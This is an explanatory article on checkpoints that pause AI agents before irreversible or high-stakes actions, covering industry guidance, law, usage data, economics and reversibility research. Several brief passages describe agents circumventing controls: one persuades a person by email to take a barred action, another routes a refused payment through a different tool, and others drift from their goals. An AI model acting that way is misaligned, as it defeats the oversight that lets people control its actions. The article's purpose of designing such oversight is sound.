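# Checkpoints Before Irreversible or High-Stakes AI Agent Actions

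## What is a checkpoint triggered by an action?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or calling other companies' services. Its user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps. Most steps, such as reading a file, do no lasting harm even when the agent gets them wrong and wastes a few minutes. But a few can, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, because the user may never recover the money.

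A checkpoint is a forced pause before a risky step, until a person or an automated reviewer allows the agent to continue. An action-triggered checkpoint begins when the agent attempts a particular kind of action, and the agent works freely the rest of the time. This is a compromise for organisations, which want the speed of an agent that works alone but remain answerable for what it does. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and recommends checkpoints at the steps that matter most.

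### One payment, from proposal to answer

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, receives the call, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer, and the loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Because the model doesn't contact the bank itself, the harness can hold back a payment whatever the model has written, provided the agent has no other route to the bank.

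Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $500 without asking. An invoice for $4,200 arrives, and the model reads it and proposes a call to the payment tool. The harness intercepts the call before anything reaches the bank, and may first reject invalid requests. An example in *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, developer documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, throws an error for any expense of zero dollars or less before a person is asked to review it. The harness then checks the call against the company's rules, which give one of three results: "allow" runs the call at once, "deny" refuses it without involving a reviewer, and "ask" holds it until someone decides. The result here is "ask" because $4,200 is over the agent's limit.

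The harness now stores the call and suspends the run. In Cloudflare's example, the software posts a notice that an expense awaits approval and gives the reviewer seven days to respond. The software can hold a request open for months without keeping the agent running. If the reviewer approves, the harness sends the payment and returns the bank's confirmation to the model. If the reviewer refuses, the harness doesn't send the payment and returns the refusal instead, preferably with a reason. The model can then try something else, such as asking the supplier for a corrected invoice. It may also try to make the same payment through a different tool, so the company's rule has to cover every tool that can move money.

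Sometimes the reviewer doesn't answer. Cloudflare suggests sending a reminder after four hours and escalating to a manager after a day. AWS's undated guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, likewise recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. IMDA recommends refusal as the default. That seems right for a payment, since a late invoice is usually a smaller problem than a wrong transfer. But refusing by default can also cause harm, for example if the agent was about to shut off a leaking valve.

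The information given to the reviewer matters as much as the pause. AWS asks for a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. IMDA wants the request to be short and the risk to be clear, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. These recommendations conflict slightly, because the agent's reasoning is the easiest part of a request to read but perhaps the least trustworthy. For a reviewer of the $4,200 payment, the invoice and the supplier's account number on file would be better evidence than the model's explanation of why the payment is correct.

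Some tools also let the reviewer edit the call, for instance to correct the account number, before the harness executes it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes software from LangChain, a maker of agent-building tools, that lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a call.

Real products can blur the distinction between the three rule answers. One of IMDA's case studies describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It reads files without asking but asks before it modifies them, and one approval then covers the rest of that session. It also asks before it runs a command on the computer, and that approval is permanent for that project or command. For tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call other software,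 the user writes allow, ask and deny rules. A single approval can therefore turn an "ask" into an "allow" for a long series of calls that nobody has yet seen.

A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, shows how "deny" works. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits before it executes. The framework presents both accounts as examples of good practice, but neither includes figures on how many bad actions the controls have stopped.

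### The five usual triggers

Payments, deletions, outbound messages, deployments and the use of credentials most often call for a pause. Official and commercial guidance agrees most closely on the first three. Cloudflare lists payments, deletions and external communications as operations that need oversight, and IMDA gives the same three as examples of irreversible actions. Deployments and credentials come up mainly with coding agents. In the IMDA case study, Tencent advises stricter approval requirements for projects with access to secrets, live systems or software release pipelines.

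A checkpoint on payments guards against money going to the wrong place, in the wrong amount or for the wrong thing. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Nobody attacked the system and the instruction was harmless, but asking the user to confirm the purchase would have prevented the mistake.

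Deleting data is dangerous when no other copy exists. One command can remove years of records, and the loss may go unnoticed until someone needs them. If the company keeps a snapshot (a stored copy of the earlier data), the same command may be only a nuisance. This is presumably why IMDA's example is "permanently" deleting data.

Outbound messages can reveal confidential information or commit an organisation to something, and the sender cannot make a recipient forget what they have read. Shavit and colleagues also point out that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to perform it instead. A checkpoint on messages therefore helps stop the agent from getting around its other restrictions.

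A deployment puts new code or settings into live use, where a fault can reach every user at once. Engineers can often restore the old version, but not always before the new one has overwritten customers' data or taken a service offline. Pausing before deployment lets someone check for faults the tests may have missed.

Credentials are a different sort of trigger, since using one may do no harm by itself. A password or an API key (a code that lets one program use another in its owner's name) lets the agent do whatever the owner could do, and the agent's actions look like the owner's to the system receiving them. A checkpoint before the agent uses a credential guards against the agent gaining powers that its user never meant to give it, and against the credential leaking to somebody who can keep using it until the owner cancels it. IMDA suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the user takes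 over and types in the password or key.

### Irreversible is not the same as high-stakes

An action is irreversible if no one can undo it or repair its effects with limited money or effort, and high-stakes if it could do serious harm. Many actions are both, such as a large transfer to a fraudster, but IMDA lists the two as separate grounds for a checkpoint. Its high-stakes examples are edits to sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, and actions that may create legal liability.

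An email to a colleague that proposes lunch at noon when the user meant one o'clock is irreversible but not high-stakes. The agent cannot unsend it, and the worst outcome is an hour's wait. Changing a hospital patient's recorded allergies is high-stakes, even if the database keeps every earlier version and staff can restore the old entry in full within seconds. A doctor might prescribe from the wrong entry before anyone restores the right one, and after that, restoring the record no longer undoes the harm. Some actions are only partly reversible, such as a purchase that can be refunded less a fee.

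The distinction affects how many pauses an agent will cause. AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them without asking. "Notify" actions are medium-risk, and they go ahead but an operator is told. "Approve" actions are high-risk *or* irreversible, and need a person's explicit consent. Software at the gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier before a call can run. An automated filter removes clear policy violations, so reviewers see mainly the doubtful cases.

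The "or" in the third tier is cautious, but taken literally it would require a lot of review. A reviewer would have to check the lunch email as well as the transfer to the fraudster. If sent communications count as irreversible, as they do for IMDA, almost every message an agent sends would need review too. In practice, designers seem to use thresholds to account for the stakes. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA's example of a critical step is a payment above a predefined amount, although a small payment can be just as hard to recover as a large one.

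### How the design differs from its neighbours

The simplest alternative is to have a person approve every call. In the range of arrangements IMDA describes, a person may approve every action, approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or merely observe and perhaps audit afterwards. Action-triggered checkpoints fall in the middle of that range. Approving every call may be safer for a short task with only a few calls. But an agent can make hundreds of calls in a run, nearly all of them harmless, and Bengio and colleagues judge it impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. They also report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, a core weakness of the method.

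Reviewing logs afterwards takes much less time than approving actions in advance. The agent never waits, and a person can cover far more actions by reading a list than by answering questions one at a time. Shavit and colleagues recommend that the company operating an agent give users such a log, provided that actions people can review only after the fact are easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A log can't undo an action. If the company learns from the log on Friday that the agent deleted a folder on Tuesday, it can restore the folder from a Monday snapshot, but the log is of little use if there is no snapshot. Logs and checkpoints therefore complement each other, and reversibility is a fair guide to which of them an action needs.

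A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's tools cannot affect any other system, so any damage stays inside. For writing and testing code, this is often better protection than a checkpoint because it requires no one's attention. A sandbox cannot help when the purpose of an action is to affect something outside it. An agent that pays invoices has to reach the bank, so it needs a checkpoint at that point. Sandboxes may also fail to contain an agent. Shavit and colleagues doubted in 2023 that the sandboxes available then were well suited to limiting highly capable agents.

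### Where the idea came from, and who now asks for it

Asking a person to confirm a dangerous command is much older than AI agents. Shavit and colleagues called human authorisation a standard way to limit egregious failures, and applied it to agents with the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction. They also proposed a duration cap, under which an agent "times out" until a person reviews and reauthorises it. They left open which interactions should always need approval (forming a contract is one candidate), how to give the approver enough context, and whether something like a minimum review time could prevent rubber-stamping. They also warned that their practices, even taken together, would not fully mitigate the risks of the AI systems of the time.

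Companies then built versions of the idea into commercial products. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, cites Operator and products from AWS and LangChain as evidence that the major platforms have converged on pausing before consequential actions. It was published in July 2026, after a meeting in May, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main report sets research priorities. A companion report on managing agents calls for human decisions at points that organisations should define according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Organisations may relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

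The agreement on what to do is impressively broad, but it doesn't measure how well checkpoints work. The companion report draws on input from the companies whose practices it describes. It is also not independent of Singapore's guidance, since IMDA staff sat on the steering committee and helped coordinate the writing.

That guidance is the most specific of the official texts. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide and dates Singapore's first version to 22 January 2026. Version 1.5, revised after feedback from more than 60 companies, followed on 20 May, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. Besides high-stakes and irreversible actions, IMDA names two further grounds for a checkpoint. One is unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The other is a limit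 that users set for themselves, such as on purchases above a certain sum.

The European Union has gone further by making its rules law, but those rules are less precise. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for, so an agent does not become high-risk merely because it can send a payment. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. For high-risk systems, the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people in charge be able to understand and monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A provider might well build checkpoints to give people these powers to intervene, but the article imposes no general duty to pause before an irreversible action.

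Paragraph 5 comes closest to such a duty. It covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as the face. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

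None of this applies yet. Article 14 was to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed it. The amended text sets 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

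## Why pause at certain actions instead of after a set time?

A duration cap is simpler to set up than an action-triggered checkpoint because nobody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous. The company only picks how long the agent may run before a person reviews its work, such as 30 minutes. Some companies cap steps or spending instead of time. Shavit and colleagues proposed the duration cap because they worried that agents might accidentally run for a long time unsupervised.

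Developers use both caps and checkpoints. Of the 35 developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven described making users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions, and three described timeouts for agents that exceeded their expected time or budget. Step limits may be more common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This is in effect a step limit, though the designers may not have thought of it as one.

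### What each limit catches

The main argument for pausing at certain actions is that an agent can do harm between timed pauses. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) point out in *SAFETY SENTRY* that a single misjudged action can cause irreversible harm. A payment or a deletion may take only seconds. If an agent deletes a folder 11 minutes into a half-hour interval, the folder has been gone for 19 minutes before anyone looks. A company relying on timed pauses would have to stop the agent before every call to be sure of a pause before the deletion.

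A checkpoint also makes the reviewer's job easier, because they judge one action that hasn't happened yet. At the end of a set interval, they have to read through half an hour of work, some of which they can no longer change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and defend software, treats reversibility as the most important test of how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". According to the paper, checkpoints don't work when an action has to happen faster than a competent person could review it, as in some responses to a cyberattack. The company must then either let the system act without approval or not automate the action at all.

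Limits on actions can also protect a run when nobody is available to review it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts working on its own after its user has been away for 30 minutes and continues overnight. Its policy allows inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance on the local machine, but forbids payments, publication and destructive changes. A half-hour cap on the run would have left the agent idle until morning. The paper demonstrates only one session, so it provides little evidence about how safe unattended overnight runs usually are.

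Whoever writes a list of triggers will miss some, and a timed pause doesn't depend on their foresight. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one call out of a thousand. Over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Timed pauses don't reduce that chance if the person lets the run continue each time, but they can limit how long the agent keeps building on an error. This matters because one error can influence several later steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes.

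Agents may also drift from the task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents by giving them a goal and exposing them to competing ones. All of them tended to drift more in long tasks with adversarial pressure. Newer agents seem to drift less. In a simulated trading task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to their goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure. However, when researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. So a pause may not be enough to correct a drifting agent, and the person may have to restart it without the old record.

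The longer a task runs, the more likely it also is that the agent's permission is out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth, because the user has changed the instructions or the task is already complete. A checkpoint would catch this only if the call were on the list of actions that trigger a pause.

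A company can't tell from any of this how long the cap should be. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, finds no general, validated theory of how they deteriorate. Some of the studies it covers suggest that agents lose coherence abruptly instead of gradually. If so, there is no obvious point, at 30 minutes or any other time, when an agent becomes unreliable.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

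Checkpoints on irreversible actions are practical only if those actions are fairly rare. The largest set of figures on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two data sources that can't be joined.

The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its Claude models. Claude labelled the calls and judged about 8,000 of them (0.8%) to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval, made 80% of the calls. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, ranging from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

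The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Even at the peak, a 45-minute cap on each turn would have stopped only about one turn in a thousand.

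As users gained experience, they let the agent run without approval more often but also interrupted it more. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although the company acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more help. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which are problems a duration cap is meant to catch.

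These figures have serious limits. They come from one provider, which sells the agents and uses the results to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Claude made the labels, and privacy constraints prevented the provider's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Validation showed that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper bound. The provider's staff also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. The data end in early 2026, and agents have changed quickly since.

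The sample also counts calls rather than tasks, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times has far more weight than one that sends a single email. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8%. A company that also wants checkpoints on high-stakes but reversible actions would need more pauses.

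The most important limitation for comparing these checkpoints with timed pauses is that Claude judged each API call in isolation. If an agent did damage through a thousand small edits that could each be undone, the study would record a thousand reversible actions. Since only 0.8% of calls were judged irreversible, checkpoints on such calls would probably be infrequent in work like this, but the other 99.2% weren't necessarily harmless.

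### One run under both limits

A hypothetical agent works for eight hours and makes 1,000 calls at an even pace, about one every 29 seconds. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and each of those triggers a checkpoint, the agent pauses eight times. A 30-minute cap would instead divide the run into 16 intervals, and a person would look at the work after each one.

The cap requires twice as many reviews, but their timing is unrelated to the eight irreversible calls. The last review comes after the run ends, which leaves 15 pauses among the 1,000 calls. A particular irreversible call therefore has about a 1.5% chance of coming immediately after a pause, and the chance that at least one of the eight does is about 11%. On average, an irreversible call is 15 minutes old when the person sees it. If it was a payment to a fraudster, a checkpoint would have let the person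 refuse it, while under the cap they can only ask the bank to try to recover the money. Shortening the cap to five minutes would produce 95 pauses during the run, but a particular irreversible call would still have less than a 10% chance of coming immediately after one.

Now suppose the agent is updating prices in an online shop. All 1,000 calls are edits that staff can reverse from the shop's records, and none is on the list of triggers. Forty minutes into the run, the agent starts leaving sales tax out of the prices. Under the 30-minute cap, a person checks the work 20 minutes later, when about 42 prices are wrong. With checkpoints alone, the agent never pauses, and about 917 prices are wrong by the end of the day. The shop can restore all of them, but it can't easily recover the tax from customers who have already paid.

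The cap does better here if the person notices the missing tax, but they might miss it if they skim a log of 60 edits. A better trigger might also have caught the problem. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the software coordinating a run should call for review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost. But someone would still have to decide what counts as unusual, and each wrong price might look normal on its own.

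### Option value

In the 1970s, economists studying decisions such as whether to build on wild land developed a more general argument for pausing before irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) introduced the idea now known as option value or quasi-option value. If you don't know how a decision will turn out and may learn more later, keeping the choice open has value, which an irreversible action destroys. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this value to arise: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

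Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old customer database. Deleting it would save the company $1,000 in licence fees, but there is a 10% chance that someone still needs the records, in which case losing them would cost $6,000. The expected value of deleting today is $1,000 − 0.1 × $6,000 = $400. If the company had to decide now, it should delete the database.

But suppose a colleague can find out by tomorrow whether anyone needs the records. If the company waits, it can delete the database in the 90% of cases where that is harmless and keep it in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. The extra $500 is the option value, which the company loses by deleting today. If the colleague's time costs $20, the pause is worth $480. The calculation uses only averages, so it doesn't assume that the company is especially cautious.

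If a snapshot is free, the company can delete the database today, restore it if anyone asks for the records, and get the same $900 without paying for the check, so pausing would waste $20. The argument therefore favours checkpoints on irreversible actions in particular. It gives little support to pausing after a set time, because a pause at an arbitrary moment preserves an option only if the agent was about to destroy one.

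A pause has no option value if the reviewer learns nothing from it, for example because they approve the request without reading it or because the information they need doesn't exist yet. A pause can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a delay in blocking an intruder gives them time to copy the company's files. Option value alone doesn't determine how much review a company can afford, which depends on what each pause costs.

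The economic argument has limits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone acts, but sometimes the only way to learn is to act. A company may learn more about a confusing notice by sending it to ten customers than by holding it back for a week, even though it can't unsend those ten copies. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, and that some of the conclusions change when the choice isn't all-or-nothing. Many agent actions come in degrees. For example, an agent may be able to pay a new supplier a small deposit first, instead of paying in full or waiting.

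### Designs that combine the two

Pausing at certain actions can catch harms that pausing after a set time misses, and vice versa, so several recent designs use both. The simplest is a rule that stops the agent if any one of several conditions is met. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that refers the action to a person if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend by itself. The spending limit works much like a time limit, but it measures money.

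*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out a fuller design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. An agent can change a development system freely, but needs approval to change the live one. Deletions need approval even in development and are blocked entirely in the live system. Each approval applies to one exact call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. Every agent and session also has budgets for tool calls, spending, and changes within a given period. These budgets could have helped the online shop, where no single edit was a problem but hundreds together were.

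Another approach is to set time limits on the agent's permissions, so the agent can keep working after some of them expire. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has an expiry time, and a long task continues by renewing permissions, with the renewals recorded in the audit log. An attacker who takes over the agent can use its permissions only until they expire.

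Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, add prices to this idea. The agent starts with few permissions and borrows more for a limited time, paying by the minute from a budget that gradually refills. In their illustration, permission to write costs three times as much as permission to read, and permission to change settings or access rights costs nine times as much. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as handling untrusted input and sensitive data while also being able to send data out. The price is 1.5 times the normal rate when the agent has one of the three and three times when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a proposal and say that how well it works in practice remains an open question.

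*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible actions, such as reading a database, to 1 for fully irreversible ones, such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. When the total reaches a limit, the agent must stop for a person's authorisation. If the eight irreversible calls in the earlier example each scored 0.5 and the limit were 3, the agent would reach the limit on the sixth call and have to stop before the seventh. This would limit the total damage, but the first six calls would go ahead without review. For an action as serious as releasing a weapon, a company or an army would surely want a checkpoint before it as well.

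No published study seems to have given agents the same tasks under a duration cap and under action-triggered checkpoints, and then compared the resulting harm. The closest experiment, in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), compared pauses during a task with a single check at the end. A model placed the pauses to minimise the user's expected time. If an agent gets each step right 91% of the time, the chance that it has made no mistake is 0.91^4, or 69%, after four steps, but only 32% after twelve. Checking early takes time, but waiting can mean a longer search for the first mistake and more work to redo. The model accounts for both by working backwards from the last step. In simulations of a 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent was at most 70% reliable per step, and only at the end when the agent was 99% reliable.

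Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit depended heavily on when the mistake happened. Checks reduced the time by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for mistakes in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

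This is decent evidence that people shouldn't wait until the end of a task to check an agent's work, but it doesn't show whether pauses should come at set times or before certain actions, because the model placed them according to the likelihood of error. The agent could also correct every mistake, so the experiment measured wasted time and not lasting harm. If followed literally, the model would let a 99% reliable agent run to the end without a check even if its ninth step deleted a company's only copy of its records. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and leave mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work.

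## When can an agent's action be undone?

In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. One wrong action can make the goal unreachable, so planning researchers have defined exactly what it means to undo an action. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) describes the world as a set of facts, each true or false. An action can run only if certain facts hold, and it then makes some facts true and others false. It is reversible if some sequence of further actions, called a reverse plan, restores exactly the facts that held before.

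The plan for undoing an action can depend on the starting state. Suppose an agent gives a contractor access to a folder. If the contractor had no access before, removing it restores the earlier state. If he already had access, the agent's action changed nothing, and removing access would take away what he had before. Both cases end in the same state, so no single reverse plan works for both. Faber and colleagues therefore define reversibility relative to a set of starting states, and call an action "uniformly" reversible if one plan works for all of them.

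The agent can still undo its action in either case if it has a record of who had access before. Overwriting a file is a more extreme example, because the same new file could have replaced countless earlier versions. Without a copy, nobody can work out which one to restore.

### What undoing costs

The basic definition treats an undo that costs $5 the same as one that costs $5 million. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget for the undo. It also covers actions with several possible outcomes, where an undo may succeed or fail.

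Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. To undo an order that hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of canceling, which brings the total to 12. These totals assume the item stays in stock. It may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, forcing another search, so the cost of undoing an order has no upper limit.

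Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the worst-case cost of recovery is small, and ask a person when that cost has no acceptable limit. This rule is sensible, but exact restoration can be too strict a standard for recovery. Most shoppers who return an item, for example, want their money back and don't care whether the item is in their cart again. A practical scheme therefore needs a category for outcomes that are good enough even though they don't restore the original state exactly.

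### Learning from experience what can't be undone

Planning methods need a complete description of what each action does. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers have tried to estimate reversibility from experience instead.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train an agent to do a task, along with a "reset policy" that returns everything to the start. Before the agent takes an action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards. In the simplest case, this is the probability that a reset would succeed. If the estimate is too low, the action doesn't run and the reset policy takes over. This is much like a checkpoint where an automated reviewer checks only whether the action can be undone.

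In a small grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. However, the reset policy has to learn what is dangerous, and it misses some dangers early in training. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), learned resets worked when mistakes were easy to reverse but failed in traps that were physically impossible to escape.

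Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define reversibility as a matter of degree in *There Is No Turning Back*. An action's degree of reversibility within K steps is the highest probability, across all the ways the agent could behave, of returning to the earlier state within those steps. With no limit on steps, an action the agent can always undo scores 1, and one it can never undo scores 0.

Calculating exactly whether an action can be undone is usually too hard, so *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) estimates it from the order of events. A glass that falls off a table and shatters is always on the table before it is on the floor, but a rubber ball can bounce back up, so either position can come first. A neural network learns to predict which of two moments, given in shuffled order, came first. If its prediction is nearly certain, the change is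 probably irreversible, and if it can do no better than 50%, the change can probably go both ways.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is at least half the true probability that the agent returns, given how it currently behaves. If the estimate is 0.01, the chance of a return is therefore at most 2%. But that chance may be low only because of the agent's habits. If the agent always files an invoice before archiving it and never takes one out of the archive, archiving looks irreversible even if one click would undo it. The method therefore needs agents whose behaviour varies.

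Long undo sequences are another difficulty. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, Ferret shows a push that takes 17 actions to reverse. Only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, so a classifier that called every action reversible would be right about 99% of the time but miss every irreversible one. About half of the levels can't be solved without an irreversible move. The version of the method used for Sokoban penalises these moves but doesn't forbid them.

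*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem with penalizing irreversible actions based only on whether the agent can get back to the earlier state. The penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so it gives an agent that has broken one no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possible states the agent's action has put out of reach:

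d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state used for comparison, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a folder holds three files with no copies. Each file is either present or deleted, so there are eight possible states. After one deletion, four of them are unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After three deletions, every state except the empty folder is unreachable, so the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875. But the measure weights every state equally, so losing a tax record counts the same as losing a holiday photo.

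The choice of comparison state also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. If the current state is compared with the start of the task, the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi. They avoid this by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. They tested these ideas only in simple grid worlds, but a company that has to undo an agent's work also has to choose a comparison state.

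All these learning methods need plenty of practice, which usually means making mistakes in a simulation. A company can't let an agent send thousands of wrong payments to learn which ones can be reversed, so for office agents, someone usually has to state in advance what each tool does and how to recover from it.

### Three conditions and five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a snapshot taken before the action. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

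A log entry such as "agent changed the price from $40 to $4" meets the first condition but not necessarily the others. The agent may lack permission to change the price back, and customers may already have ordered at $4. Waghmare and Sufi use the conditions to define one of five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
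| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A follow-up action, known beforehand, that makes up for the first one well enough and whose cost has a predictable limit | Ask, unless the cost fits a budget that someone has already approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from another person or organisation, or work with no clear end; this class also covers changes to who has access and whether a service is running | Ask each time |
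| R4, irreversible | Impossible, as with disclosed information or data destroyed for good | Never act without explicit approval |

If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines its class. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes don't depend on the stakes, so emailing a client a message with a typo is R4, while a huge purchase that can be cancelled for a modest fee is R2.

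The same kind of action can fall into different classes depending on circumstances. The table below applies the criteria to a hypothetical example of each of the five usual triggers.

| Trigger | Example | Class | Changed circumstance | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Booking a hotel room with a $30 cancellation fee | R2 | The deadline has passed, and any refund is up to the hotel manager | R3 |
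| Deletion | Deleting a private file that the agent can restore from a snapshot | R1 | No copy exists | R4 |
| Outbound message | Emailing a price list to a customer | R4 | The agent only edits a private draft, and the old version is saved | R1 |
| Deployment | Putting new code on a live website, where a fault could take it offline | R3 | The code goes to a private test server, and the agent can put back the old version | R1 |
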